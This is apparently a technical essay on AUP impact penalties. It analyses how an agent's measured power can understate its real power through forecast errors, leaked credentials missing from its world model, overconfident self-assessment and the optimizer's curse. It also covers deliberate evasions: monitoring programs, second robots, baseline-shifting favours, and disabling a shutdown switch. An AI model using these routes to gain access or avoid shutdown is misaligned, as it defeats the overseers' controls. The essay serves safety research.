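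Rollouts capture delayed effects, but small errors accumulate over the simulated steps. If the model wrongly assigns a 1% chance to a hand-over at every step, the forecast probability of a hand-over reaches about 29% after 34 simulated no-ops. Longer rollouts therefore need a more accurate model of each step.

The opposite error makes the agent useless rather than dangerous. Suppose it wrongly predicts that doing nothing will halve all four values and that no other action will. The ordinary job then looks like a large gain in power and scores −0.30, so the agent does nothing.

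### Beliefs about shutdown

In 2018, Turner worked through a similar problem in a row of three squares. The agent starts in the left square, and a human may switch it off unless it disables the switch. There are three auxiliary goals, one for being in each square. Each is worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it shuts down.

Suppose the agent believes there is a 95% chance that the human will switch it off. Disabling the switch then raises the expected value of every goal by 0.95, so the average change is also 0.95. This early version divided the penalty by the impact of a small reference action, here 0.5, which gives a penalty of 1.9. The agent can earn at most 1 from its task, so it leaves the switch alone.

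Turner then lowered the agent's believed chance of shutdown to 0.1% and had the human take a turn to get the switch out before pressing it. The scaled penalty for disabling the switch falls to 0.002, but the agent is already in its favorite square and has no reason to incur even that. When the agent sees the human get the switch out, it becomes nearly certain of shutdown, and the penalty for disabling the switch rises to about 1.9. By Turner's account, the agent then compares its actions with a world in which it is about to shut down, so it does nothing and lets the human switch it off.

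This works when the only benefit of disabling the switch is avoiding shutdown. If the agent assigns probability *p* to shutdown, disabling the switch gains it at most *p* in expected task value and incurs a penalty of 2*p*. An error in *p* changes the maximum gain and the penalty by the same factor.

The argument fails when disabling the switch has some other benefit. Suppose a shortcut that improves the agent's task score by 0.1 also cuts the cable to the switch. An agent that puts the chance of shutdown at 0.1% incurs a penalty of 0.002 and takes the shortcut. If it later sees the human reach for the switch, it will correct its belief, but the cable is already cut. Turner's account therefore depends on the agent correcting its belief before it acts.

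### Why the forecast is hard to check

An agent can check its prediction for an action only by taking that action, so it can't check what it predicted for a no-op it passed up. Its only direct evidence about no-ops comes from the times it did nothing, and a useful agent seldom does nothing. In the AUP gridworlds, about a fifth of the early training steps were no-ops because the agent explored by choosing randomly among five actions. The share will be much smaller for a deployed agent.

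Designers could make the agent idle at random moments and compare what happened next with its forecast. If nine comparable idle steps passed without a hand-over, they could reject a 29% chance of a hand-over per step with about 95% confidence. Rejecting a 1% chance would take about 300 such steps. Long rollouts would be harder to check, because the agent would have to stay idle for the whole period and colleagues might behave differently once it stopped working.

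Some learning rules also make a mistaken no-op value permanent. The update in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* keeps the larger of the old estimate and the new target, so no estimate ever falls. This is harmless in a deterministic gridworld, but it could cause trouble in an office. If a colleague once handed over credentials while the agent was idle, the no-op's value would stay high, and from then on the agent could take credentials in that situation without a penalty.

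### How earlier behavior shifts the baseline

A correct forecast can also hide a gain in power if the agent's own earlier actions changed what happens by default. In Vika's example, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination and will then keep moving unless the agent brakes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing. When the agent accelerates, a rollout penalizes it for hitting the pedestrian, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty. Braking departs from the default, so it would probably be penalized.

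The maintenance agent could shift its baseline by asking colleagues for small favors until they routinely give it whatever access it wants. It would then correctly predict that a colleague will hand over the credentials, so taking them would incur no penalty. An agent that foresaw the effect of each favor would be penalized along the way. If many small favors raise the chance of a hand-over from 0 to 100%, the scaled penalties add up to about 0.56, compared with 0.75 for taking the credentials at once, because SCALE grows as the no-op becomes more valuable. That total is still enough to deter the agent, but an agent that doesn't foresee the favors' effect is never penalized.

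The inaction baseline avoids this problem. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* observes that the agent can't change this baseline, because it doesn't depend on the agent's actions. But it requires the longer forecast and gives the agent the incentive to put the vase back on the belt. Vika proposes removing that incentive by rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

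### Language models as forecasters

For an agent built on a language model, the forecast could be text. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that uses a language model to predict the next state and reward for each action it is considering, then compares the predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that predicts the next observation from the history and the latest action in seven domains. For example, it can predict the error message from a Python script that will run out of memory. A designer could use a model like this to make two forecasts, one for the action and one for the no-op, and estimate the attainable values from each.

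The training data would probably cover the action better than inaction. In *WMLLM* (2026), an agent predicts the consequences of its candidate solution before trying it, and the prediction error becomes part of its training signal. This improves forecasts for what the agent tries. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) improves a model's predictions by showing it the outcomes of a few top-rated proposals, and doing nothing is unlikely to be among them. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the output of machine learning programs, addresses a similar gap by including failed runs in the training data. A model that has seen only clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs, where its predictions are most important to the search. Designers of a power penalty could similarly include idle periods in the training data.

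In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn written descriptions of situations into formal world models. For nine simple games, 134 of 135 world models passed internal consistency checks, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The most common differences included extra states and transitions. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid levels that the instructions ruled out.

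The results for open-ended situations are more worrying for a no-op comparison. Only one of the 11 valid world models counted for GPT-5.6 Sol included a choice between actions for any participant. If an agent has no choice in its world model, acting and doing nothing can't lead to different outcomes, so a penalty computed from that model would always be zero. Only one of the 11 included any chance events, so a colleague's decision would usually appear certain to go one way. Ten of Claude Opus 5's 11 models included chance events, and all 11 included a choice for somebody.

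The language models also gave different answers to the same request. Only 4 of the 45 language model and game pairings matched the reference in all three runs. An agent should therefore simulate the action and the no-op in the same generated world model. Otherwise, part of the measured change in power will come from differences between the two world models.

These results probably understate what the best current systems can do, because the researchers turned off the models' reasoning for the games and stronger models have since appeared. The scoring also counts some reasonable differences in detail as errors. Djaffal and colleagues didn't compute empowerment or plan with the generated models, so it isn't clear how much these differences would change a power penalty. A wrong guess about what a colleague does when the agent is idle would affect only one branch, so the subtraction wouldn't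 cancel it.

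## Abilities the world model does not represent

An agent's power can come from something its world model leaves out, such as a password in an unread file or a command the agent has never tried. This differs from misjudging the next move of a colleague whom the model includes, because the agent has no estimate of the missing power to correct.

### A password in a log file

Suppose the maintenance agent opens an old log file to look up a setting, and the file contains the administrator password, which somebody pasted there by mistake. The agent doesn't expect to find a password, so it forecasts the same attainable values for opening the file as for doing nothing. Once it has seen the password, it can log in at any time, so its attainable values are high even if it waits. The table ignores one step of discounting.

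| Moment | Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | PENALTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Before reading | Open the file | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After reading | Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After reading | Use the credentials | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

When the agent sees the contents of the file, its attainable values rise by 1.5 in total. The value of doing nothing rises by the same amount, so the penalty doesn't count the gain, as with the access key the agent didn't recognize. Using the credentials therefore scores the full 1.0, while the ordinary job scores 0.57.

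The penalty even discourages the agent from fixing the leak. If the agent reports the password and the administrators change it, the agent's values return to their starting levels. AUP counts this loss, so the scaled penalty for reporting is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43.

The inaction baseline would treat this case differently, because it compares the agent's position with a history in which it never opened the file. The agent would be penalized for as long as it knew a working password, and could end the penalty by having the password changed. Undoing an effect is also desirable in an example from Lindner and colleagues, where an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. But the inaction baseline wouldn't stop the agent from using the password, since the penalty would be the same whether the agent used it or only knew it.

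### An agent that expects to learn something

Now suppose the agent knows that log files sometimes contain passwords, and believes with probability *p* that this one does. The file is about to be deleted, so the agent can't read it later. Opening it raises the expected attainable values by 1.5*p* in total, which gives a scaled penalty of 0.75*p*. If the agent finds the password, it can score 1.0 on its next step instead of 0.55, so the expected benefit is 0.45*p*. The penalty is larger than the benefit for any *p* above zero, so the agent doesn't open the file unless it has another reason to read it.

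If the setting in the file is worth 0.03 to the agent's task, the agent will open the file when *p* is below 10%. Suppose 1% of such files contain a password and the agent knows this. It will keep opening files, with a penalty of 0.0075 each time. On average it finds a password after 100 files, by which time the penalties add up to 0.75, the same as for taking the credentials directly. The total penalty is right on average, but the agent still ends up with the password. An agent that never considered that the files might contain passwords gets one with no penalty.

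Lindner and colleagues advise against limiting the ability to predict consequences, which they call fundamental to minimizing side effects. In this example, the agent needs to predict what it might learn as well as what it might change.

### Actions missing from the model

An agent can only plan with actions it knows about. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process to agents that don't know all their own actions. These agents have an "explore" action, which reveals a new action with some probability. Whether an agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on how this probability changes after repeated failures to find a new action (*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, 2020).

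Suppose an agent has one undiscovered action, and its chance of finding it on attempt *t* is 1/(*t* + 1). After 99 attempts, there is a 1% chance that the agent still hasn't found the action, and this chance keeps falling towards zero. If the chance on each attempt is 1/(*t* + 1)² instead, the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action, however long it explores. Its value estimates would then stay too low for any goal that needs the action. The convergence proof for AUP excludes this case by assuming that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

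A model can also fail when the agent knows an action but has rarely tried it in a particular situation. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on recordings of agents pursuing one goal, then tested them on eight tasks with other goals. The new tasks combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. For example, a model trained on recordings of an agent pushing a block to a target did badly when the new task was to avoid the block.

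Nam and colleagues suspected that such a model partly learns what the recorded agent usually did next, and neglects the effect of the action it receives as input. To test this, they changed the input action while keeping the state fixed. The model's internal representations changed less in situations where the recorded agents had nearly always behaved the same way. They caution that low sensitivity to the action doesn't prove a prediction wrong.

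For a power penalty, the extreme case is easy to work out. Suppose the model ignores the action and predicts the same next states whatever the agent does. If the auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, then

$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T^{\pi}}\left[V_i(s')\right] = Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

Here *T*^π is the usual course of events under the recorded behaviour. The action *a* doesn't appear in the middle expression, so every penalty is zero. Records of well-behaved maintenance agents could produce a model like this, because those agents would almost never have taken credentials. Several models trained on the same records would probably have the same flaw.

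Nam and colleagues also gave simpler models the exact positions of all the objects, to rule out errors in vision. These models performed well on new tasks that involved only free movement. When the task involved contact between objects, their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Better perception alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### Models that keep only what the task needs

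Some world models leave things out by design. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as correct on value even when it is wrong about the full range of observations. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), these models can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity, which gives designers a practical reason to use them.

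A task that rewards an agent only for keeping a company's systems running can have the same value whether or not the agent has administrator credentials. A world model trained only on this task can represent both situations as one state and still predict the task's value perfectly. The value of every auxiliary goal computed from that model will then be the same in both situations, so the agent can take the credentials without a penalty.

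Grimm shows that as designers add policies and value functions, fewer models qualify as equivalent, until only the true one is left. Training the model on the auxiliary goals as well as the task should therefore help it represent more of the agent's abilities. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured a similar effect in a simulated environment where four known quantities mattered. A model trained to predict one combination of them captured 10% of their variation, compared with 76.5% for a model trained on all four. Each additional independent target led the model to represent one more quantity.

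A single target was enough when the model also learned to reconstruct its observations and all four quantities were visible in every frame. The loss is therefore most likely for facts that don't appear directly on the agent's screen, such as which accounts can override which others. Training a model to predict the next observation doesn't guarantee that it learns such facts either. In another of Vakalis's environments, tracking a hidden quantity would have improved next-token prediction by only about 0.3%, and the model didn't learn to track it until it was trained to predict it directly.

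MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choices, but not what it will see. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the models of 80 MuZero agents, trained across three simple environments, with the real dynamics. The model's error was larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. When the program searched without guidance from its policy, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments.

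Auxiliary values depend on unfamiliar action sequences, because the agent doesn't normally pursue its auxiliary goals. MuZero does well because its search stays close to its usual behavior, where its model is more accurate, but a power penalty can't rely on staying close to familiar behavior.

### Skills without value estimates

An agent may also have abilities that its value estimates don't reflect. Suppose the maintenance agent is built on a language model that learned from technical manuals how to copy a database to another server, and would do so competently if asked. The network that estimates its auxiliary values was trained only on maintenance work, so it assigns no special value to having access to the database.

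*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning, in which animals' learning didn't show in their behaviour until a reward made it useful. The paper also describes VISR, an algorithm that learns a range of skills without any task reward. It then needs only brief experience of a new task's reward to identify which skills to use. Before an agent has had that experience, an estimator trained on its existing tasks might miss most of what the agent could do.

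*General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a possible way to find such skills. It shows how to recover the true dynamics of an environment from the behaviour of an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The agent's policy therefore contains this knowledge, but a penalty computed from a separate value network doesn't use it. Testing a copy of the agent on the auxiliary goals would use it directly.

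### Does it matter how the agent sees the world?

In an essay on AUP, Turner asked whether the agent's ontology (the categories it uses to describe the world) has to be reasonable, and answered "Who cares." Under earlier proposals, the agent had to recognize the things people want to protect, but an AUP agent examines its own abilities instead. Turner specified that this described the concept, not any particular formula, and that a gap remained between concept and execution.

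The penalty can be correct even if the world model's ontology is strange, as long as it is complete. For example, a model might have no category for "administrator" and represent an administrator account as an unlabelled pattern of numbers. If that pattern makes the right difference to the attainable values, the penalty will still be right. This doesn't hold if the model leaves the account out, because the formula uses the agent's estimate of its power rather than its actual power. The agent can't find a missing ability by examining its own estimates.

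### Can an agent with a terrible model do much harm?

In 2018, Turner thought inaccurate models were unlikely to allow a large impact in practice. Turner argued that an agent with a terrible model probably couldn't have a large impact unless someone initially placed it near the means to do so.

This is plausible for an agent that is bad at everything. If a plan to take over a data center has ten steps and the agent completes each step correctly half the time, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. But a maintenance agent is useful because it works close to important systems, so Turner's condition fails from the start.

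An agent can also model its task very well and everything else poorly. MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, but when He and colleagues tested it in simpler environments, its model was unreliable for actions it rarely took. A maintenance agent with the same weakness could carry out long, complicated repairs and still badly misjudge what a new account would let it do.

An agent can cause some large effects without a good world model. It might delete the only backup by mistake, or restore an old configuration file to fix a fault without noticing that the file also puts the agent's account back in the administrator group. The agent can't deliberately use access it doesn't know about, but an attacker who takes control of the agent can use it.

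The conjecture is weakest when the agent keeps learning. In the log-file example, the agent's model is wrong when it gains access but has been corrected by the time it uses that access. The error removes the penalty for gaining access, and the correction doesn't restore it. Turner also expected AUP agents to be safer during training because they would avoid an action as soon as they realized it had big consequences, but this works only if they realize it before they act.

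Turner expected AUP to be less robust for less intelligent agents, which may not recognize how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. The examples here support that. Turner also expected the method to become fully robust before agents reached human level. That would require agents to get better at judging their own abilities as they became more capable in general.

### Do language model agents know what they can do?

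Researchers have tested this by asking language models how likely they are to succeed at a task. They often report AUROC, which is the probability that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Claude models. In a second experiment, each model received nine consecutive offers of paid work, half of which it was capable of completing. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Even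 after seeing their earlier failures, all the models predicted success more than half the time.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own predictions. This suggests that the stated probabilities are informative about what guides the models' decisions. It also means that an error in self-assessment can lead directly to a bad choice.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 harder software tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It did this either before the attempt, when it could read but not edit the code, or after seeing the proposed solution.

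| Model | Actual success | Predicted success, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between AUROC values are uncertain. Newer models have also since replaced all three. The predictions were much more often too high than too low. Across all the methods, agents predicted at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the attempts that failed, but less than a 30% chance for only 11% of those that succeeded.

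An overconfident agent can receive too small a penalty, because the penalty depends on the difference between two estimates of its power, and overestimating both can shrink that difference. Suppose credentials raise an agent's true chance of achieving some goal from 30% to 90%, but the agent estimates 97% without them and 99% with them. It then measures a gain of 2 percentage points instead of 60. Gemini 3 Pro's predictions before the attempt averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room for any new resource to increase them.

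Claude Opus 4.5 also came to underestimate its chances as it worked. Its average predicted chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate. The average drop was somewhat larger for attempts that eventually succeeded (46 points) than for those that failed (38 points).

Training can improve self-assessment. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for stating probabilities that matched the eventual outcome of each task. In three text-based environments, the AUROC of its predictions rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this gain came from simple cues, since a formula using only the step number and output length scored about 0.8 or higher. After Hathidara controlled for those cues, the trained model still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained model was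 near chance.

The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. This is encouraging for a power penalty, which requires estimates of which goals the agent can achieve. But this kind of training requires records of success and failure, so to learn how well it could take control of a company's servers, an agent would have to try, presumably in a closed test environment.

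Asking an agent to rate its own abilities may not be the best way to estimate them. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance. Performance also varied widely between tasks built from the same dataset, so accurate estimates for one auxiliary goal are weak evidence that estimates for the next will be accurate. By contrast, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.841 for a predictor that used only fixed properties of software tasks, available before the agent started work. That set of tasks was easier than the one Kaddour and colleagues used, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

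### Abilities that appear later

A language model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, points out that testing a prompt can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), agents improved when their prompts included examples of their own earlier successes. In one test, an agent that started without human examples and collected its own from 4,000 training tasks still did worse than it did with five examples written by people. An estimate of that agent's abilities made before it received those five examples would have been too low.

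Researchers also study this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They train a "password-locked" model to answer well only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, then test whether others can recover the ability without the phrase. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a strong method that needs only a few correct demonstrations. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), changing the internal activations of eleven locked models, without altering their weights, worked as well as fine-tuning. These experiments show that a model's ordinary answers can greatly understate what it can do, but not how often this happens when nobody has hidden an ability.

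It is also not obvious when to stop looking for abilities the world model does not represent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task. It warns that a technique discovered after release could reveal that the model needed stronger safeguards.

AUP treats such a discovery like the password in the log file. Suppose engineers install a new tool overnight that lets the maintenance agent control every server. The next morning, the agent's attainable values are higher whether it acts or does nothing, so comparing the two cases doesn't reveal the gain. Designers could instead compare the values before and after each update, and restrict the agent if they rise sharply. They would have to try equally hard to draw out its abilities both times, because a weak test after the update could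 hide the gain.

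## Plans that exploit errors in measured power

A planning agent compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score. A plan can score well because it gains little power or because the agent underestimates the power it gains. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose penalty is badly underestimated. This can happen even if the agent doesn't tamper with its estimates or intend to deceive anybody.

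### How search selects favorable errors

Suppose the maintenance agent can think of many ways to get administrator access, such as resetting a password or restoring an old account from a backup. Each of these plans has a reward of 1.0 and a true scaled penalty of 0.75. The agent's estimate of each penalty has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15. The ordinary job scores 0.55, so the agent does that job only if its estimated penalty for every one of these plans is above 0.45.

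For a single plan, an estimate below 0.45 requires an error of two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. For *N* plans, the average lowest estimate is

$$0.75 - 0.15\,m_N$$

where *m_N* is the average highest value among *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Plans compared | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one is below 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2% |
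| 10 | 0.52 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | Nearly 100% |

The estimates are equally accurate in every row. A designer who checked them on randomly chosen plans would find them right on average. But when the agent chooses among 100 plans, it expects the one it picks to score about 0.63, while that plan's true score is 0.25.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

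A larger penalty weight helps less as the agent compares more plans. If the designers double λ to 2, the ordinary job scores 0.50, and a plan to get administrator access beats it only if its estimated penalty is below 0.25. With 100 plans, the chance that at least one does so falls from 90% to about 4%. With 10,000 plans, it is about 99%. An agent that plans four steps ahead with ten actions to choose from at each step has 10,000 sequences to compare, although their errors would not be independent.

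The effect is also weaker when the plans really differ. In a 2007 correction to the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler confirm that the average disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that makes it possible to work out how much of an apparently low penalty is real. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the real share is

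$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{true values})}{\text{Var}(\text{true values}) + \text{Var}(\text{errors})}$$

Suppose the true penalties of the 1,000 plans also vary around 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Half of any apparent reduction in penalty is then real. The lowest estimate averages 0.06 and that plan's true penalty averages 0.41, so its true score is about 0.59. This is slightly better than the ordinary job, so the search has found a reasonable plan even though the agent greatly underestimates its penalty. If the true penalties have a standard deviation of only 0.05, just a tenth of the reduction is real, and the chosen plan has a true penalty of about 0.70 and a true score of 0.30. The harm therefore depends on whether any low-power plans earn the higher reward.

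### Correlated and heavy-tailed errors

Plans often share steps, and therefore errors. If 1,000 plans use only ten different accounts, and the error depends only on the account, the agent is effectively comparing ten plans, so the lowest estimate averages 0.52 instead of 0.26. More generally, if every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the gap between the average lowest estimate and the true value is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the lowest of 100 estimates averages 0.63.

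The drawback of correlated estimates is that they go wrong together. With perfect correlation, there is a 2% chance that the agent underestimates the power gained from every plan badly enough to prefer any of them to the ordinary job. If the designers then notice the problem and forbid one plan, the agent's estimate for the next one has the same error.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every option is harmless because it doesn't change their ranking. Errors in a power penalty are rarely that uniform. The no-op's penalty is always exactly zero, and the agent may estimate the penalty for the ordinary job accurately because it has done that job many times. If it underestimates the penalty by 0.35 only for plans that use administrator credentials, it will choose one of those plans.

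Heavy-tailed errors, in which rare mistakes are very large, make selection more dangerous. Suppose the agent's estimates are correct except that one plan in 500 gets an estimated penalty of zero, perhaps because the world model leaves out the account involved. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.034, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. If errors with that standard deviation were normally distributed, an agent comparing 1,000 plans would almost never get an estimate below 0.45. With the rare large mistakes, there is an 86% chance that at least one plan appears to have no penalty. Raising λ doesn't help, because λ multiplies the estimated penalty, which is zero for such a plan.

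With normal errors, a lower measured penalty still implies a lower true penalty on average, but in the heavy-tailed example, a plan with an estimated penalty of zero always has a true penalty of 0.75.

Such mistakes are hard to notice in ordinary use. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs from a language model. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. In ordinary samples, the reward goes up with acceptability, so it looks informative. Optimizing for the reward makes the third output much more common. To catch similar errors in a power penalty, one would test the estimates on the plans that the agent's search ranks highest rather than on typical plans.

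### Devices that hold the auxiliary values constant

The exploits described so far depend on errors in the agent's estimates. The literature on AUP also describes plans that would work even with perfect estimates, because they make attainable utility a poor measure of the power designers care about.

In 2018, Turner described a plan he called observational wireheading. The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing. The device does nothing while the agent pursues its main goal, but if the agent pursues an auxiliary goal, the device controls what the agent observes so that the agent can't score higher on that goal than before.

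The maintenance agent could do something similar in software. Before receiving the offer of administrator credentials, it writes a program that monitors its commands and restricts its account whenever they begin to serve one of the four auxiliary goals. The restrictions keep the attainable values at 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the same as for doing nothing, so PENALTY for taking the credentials is zero. If writing the program delays the work and reduces the reward by 0.1, the whole plan scores 0.9, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary job.

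Every number in that calculation is correct. If somebody switched the agent to the first auxiliary goal, it would attain only 0.5. More training data would therefore not raise the penalty. The agent still has full use of the credentials for its own task and for anything else the program doesn't block.

A commenter on Turner's proposal suggested a device that also defeats rollouts. The device watches the agent and, if the agent stops acting, undoes everything the agent has done since building it. A rollout simulates the agent's action followed by a long wait, so in the simulation the device restores the original situation and the penalty almost vanishes. The real agent keeps working, so the device never starts the clean-up. Turner replied that a clean-up uses energy and other resources, which is itself an impact. The commenter answered that the device could offset this by saving resources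 that people would otherwise have wasted. Neither tested the idea, and building such a device would take far more skill than finding an underestimated plan.

### An agent that restricts its own future

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, identified the general problem behind these devices. A penalty on what the agent could do in the future depends on the actions available to it, so the agent can lower the penalty by ruling out some of those actions in advance.

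Armstrong's 2020 essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* illustrates this in a gridworld. The agent earns its reward by reaching a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, which would make the auxiliary goal easier to attain. With a large penalty weight, the agent therefore takes a long, winding corridor. But if it can disable its own ability to turn while walking, it can take the short route without a penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the red button.

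Most of the essay is about a cleverer version, in which the agent builds a second robot. This plan avoids any penalty under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent assembles the robot next to itself, which doesn't change how quickly the agent could walk to the red button. It programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes after that. Switching the robot on incurs no penalty either, because the agent could still reach the button as quickly as before. From then on the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty, and the robot is free to act.

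*Appendix*, an earlier essay in the same series, shows how much power can go unpenalized this way. Its gridworld contains squares that permanently give any robot that reaches them the ability to teleport. A penalized agent walks in a zigzag so that it always stays two moves away from the nearest one. If it has the parts for a second robot, it builds one and waits, and the second robot goes straight to a teleporter and then to the blue button. Turner commented that the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop matching its actual power. He called this the main open problem in impact measurement.

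The trick requires the agent to give up some control, because if it could order the second robot to go to the red button, that ability would count towards its own attainable value. With the inaction baseline, the second robot also has to respect some limits. Armstrong finds that this baseline still prevents the agent from becoming too weak, but that a second robot often lets it gain more power than the penalty would otherwise allow.

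Designers want some kinds of self-restriction. If the maintenance agent asks for an account that can only restart one server, its measured power is low because its real power is low. An agent that takes full credentials, along with a rule against using them for the four auxiliary goals, gets a similarly low measurement, but the rule covers only the uses that the designers chose to measure. Armstrong describes this as a change from limiting the agent's ability to affect certain things to merely limiting whether it affects them. The weaker limit may still be useful if the list of auxiliary goals is long and well chosen, but then the designers again have to list what they care about.

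### Measuring the agent's own reward

One of Turner's replies was the own-reward penalty, under which the agent can't get better at its task without raising its measured power. This rules out the monitoring program, which works only because the goals used to measure power differ from the agent's own goal.

It doesn't rule out a second robot, because the penalty still compares each action with doing nothing. Suppose the second robot will be ready at turn *N* if the agent works without a break. Armstrong's agent programs it to behave differently depending on when it is finished:

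| What the agent does now | Robot finished | What the robot does first | Robot starts on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues building | Turn *N* | Holds the agent back for one turn | Turn *N* + 1 |
| Pauses for one turn | Turn *N* + 1 | Starts at once | Turn *N* + 1 |

The expected reward is the same in both rows, so continuing to build doesn't increase the agent's measured ability compared with pausing. The same is true at every turn until the robot is finished. After that, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty.

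Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that an agent can undermine AUP if it can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions. He had fixed many earlier problems by changing the formula and expected that somebody would fix this one too. He conceded that this problem had survived all the other changes, which was some evidence that it was harder.

### Intent verification

Turner's other reply, from 2018, was a filter that he called intent verification. Building a device to hold auxiliary values constant is a detour from the agent's task, so the filter checks whether each action helps with the task. It allows an action only if

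$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) > Q_{\text{task}}(s,\varnothing)$$

where Q_task is calculated from the task reward without any penalty. Any other action gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the agent could ever earn, so it never takes that action. Writing the monitoring program doesn't maintain any computers, so the filter should block it. For agents whose single actions are as large as "go to the shop and buy food", Turner suggested a stricter rule that allows only the best action for the task, or nearly the best, and doing nothing.

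The main difficulty is that Q_task assumes that, from the next step on, the agent will pursue its task without any penalty. Suppose an agent makes paperclips and each one takes five movements. After the first movement, an unpenalized agent might abandon the paperclip to acquire resources for making billions of them. The first movement would then be wasted, so the filter would block it as no better than doing nothing. The commenter who raised this concluded that the filter would allow ordinary work only when an action completes a paperclip. Steps towards acquiring resources would pass the filter, and only the power penalty would be left to stop them.

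Turner accepted that the filter would block some harmless actions, but thought designers could adjust it and that it was better to start too strict than too lenient. The other participants were less confident. One replied that all the difficulty might lie in making the method lenient enough to be useful without allowing harmful behavior.

Armstrong objected that the filter can't distinguish an agent that evades the penalty from one that is deliberately modest. An agent that makes one paperclip and then stops also takes an action that doesn't maximize paperclips. Turner answered that the filter compares each action with doing nothing, not with the best plan, so many modest plans should pass. How many is an open question. Turner also agreed that in a fully predictable world, the filter would make an agent put off its work until the last possible moment, because starting now is no better than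 starting one step later.

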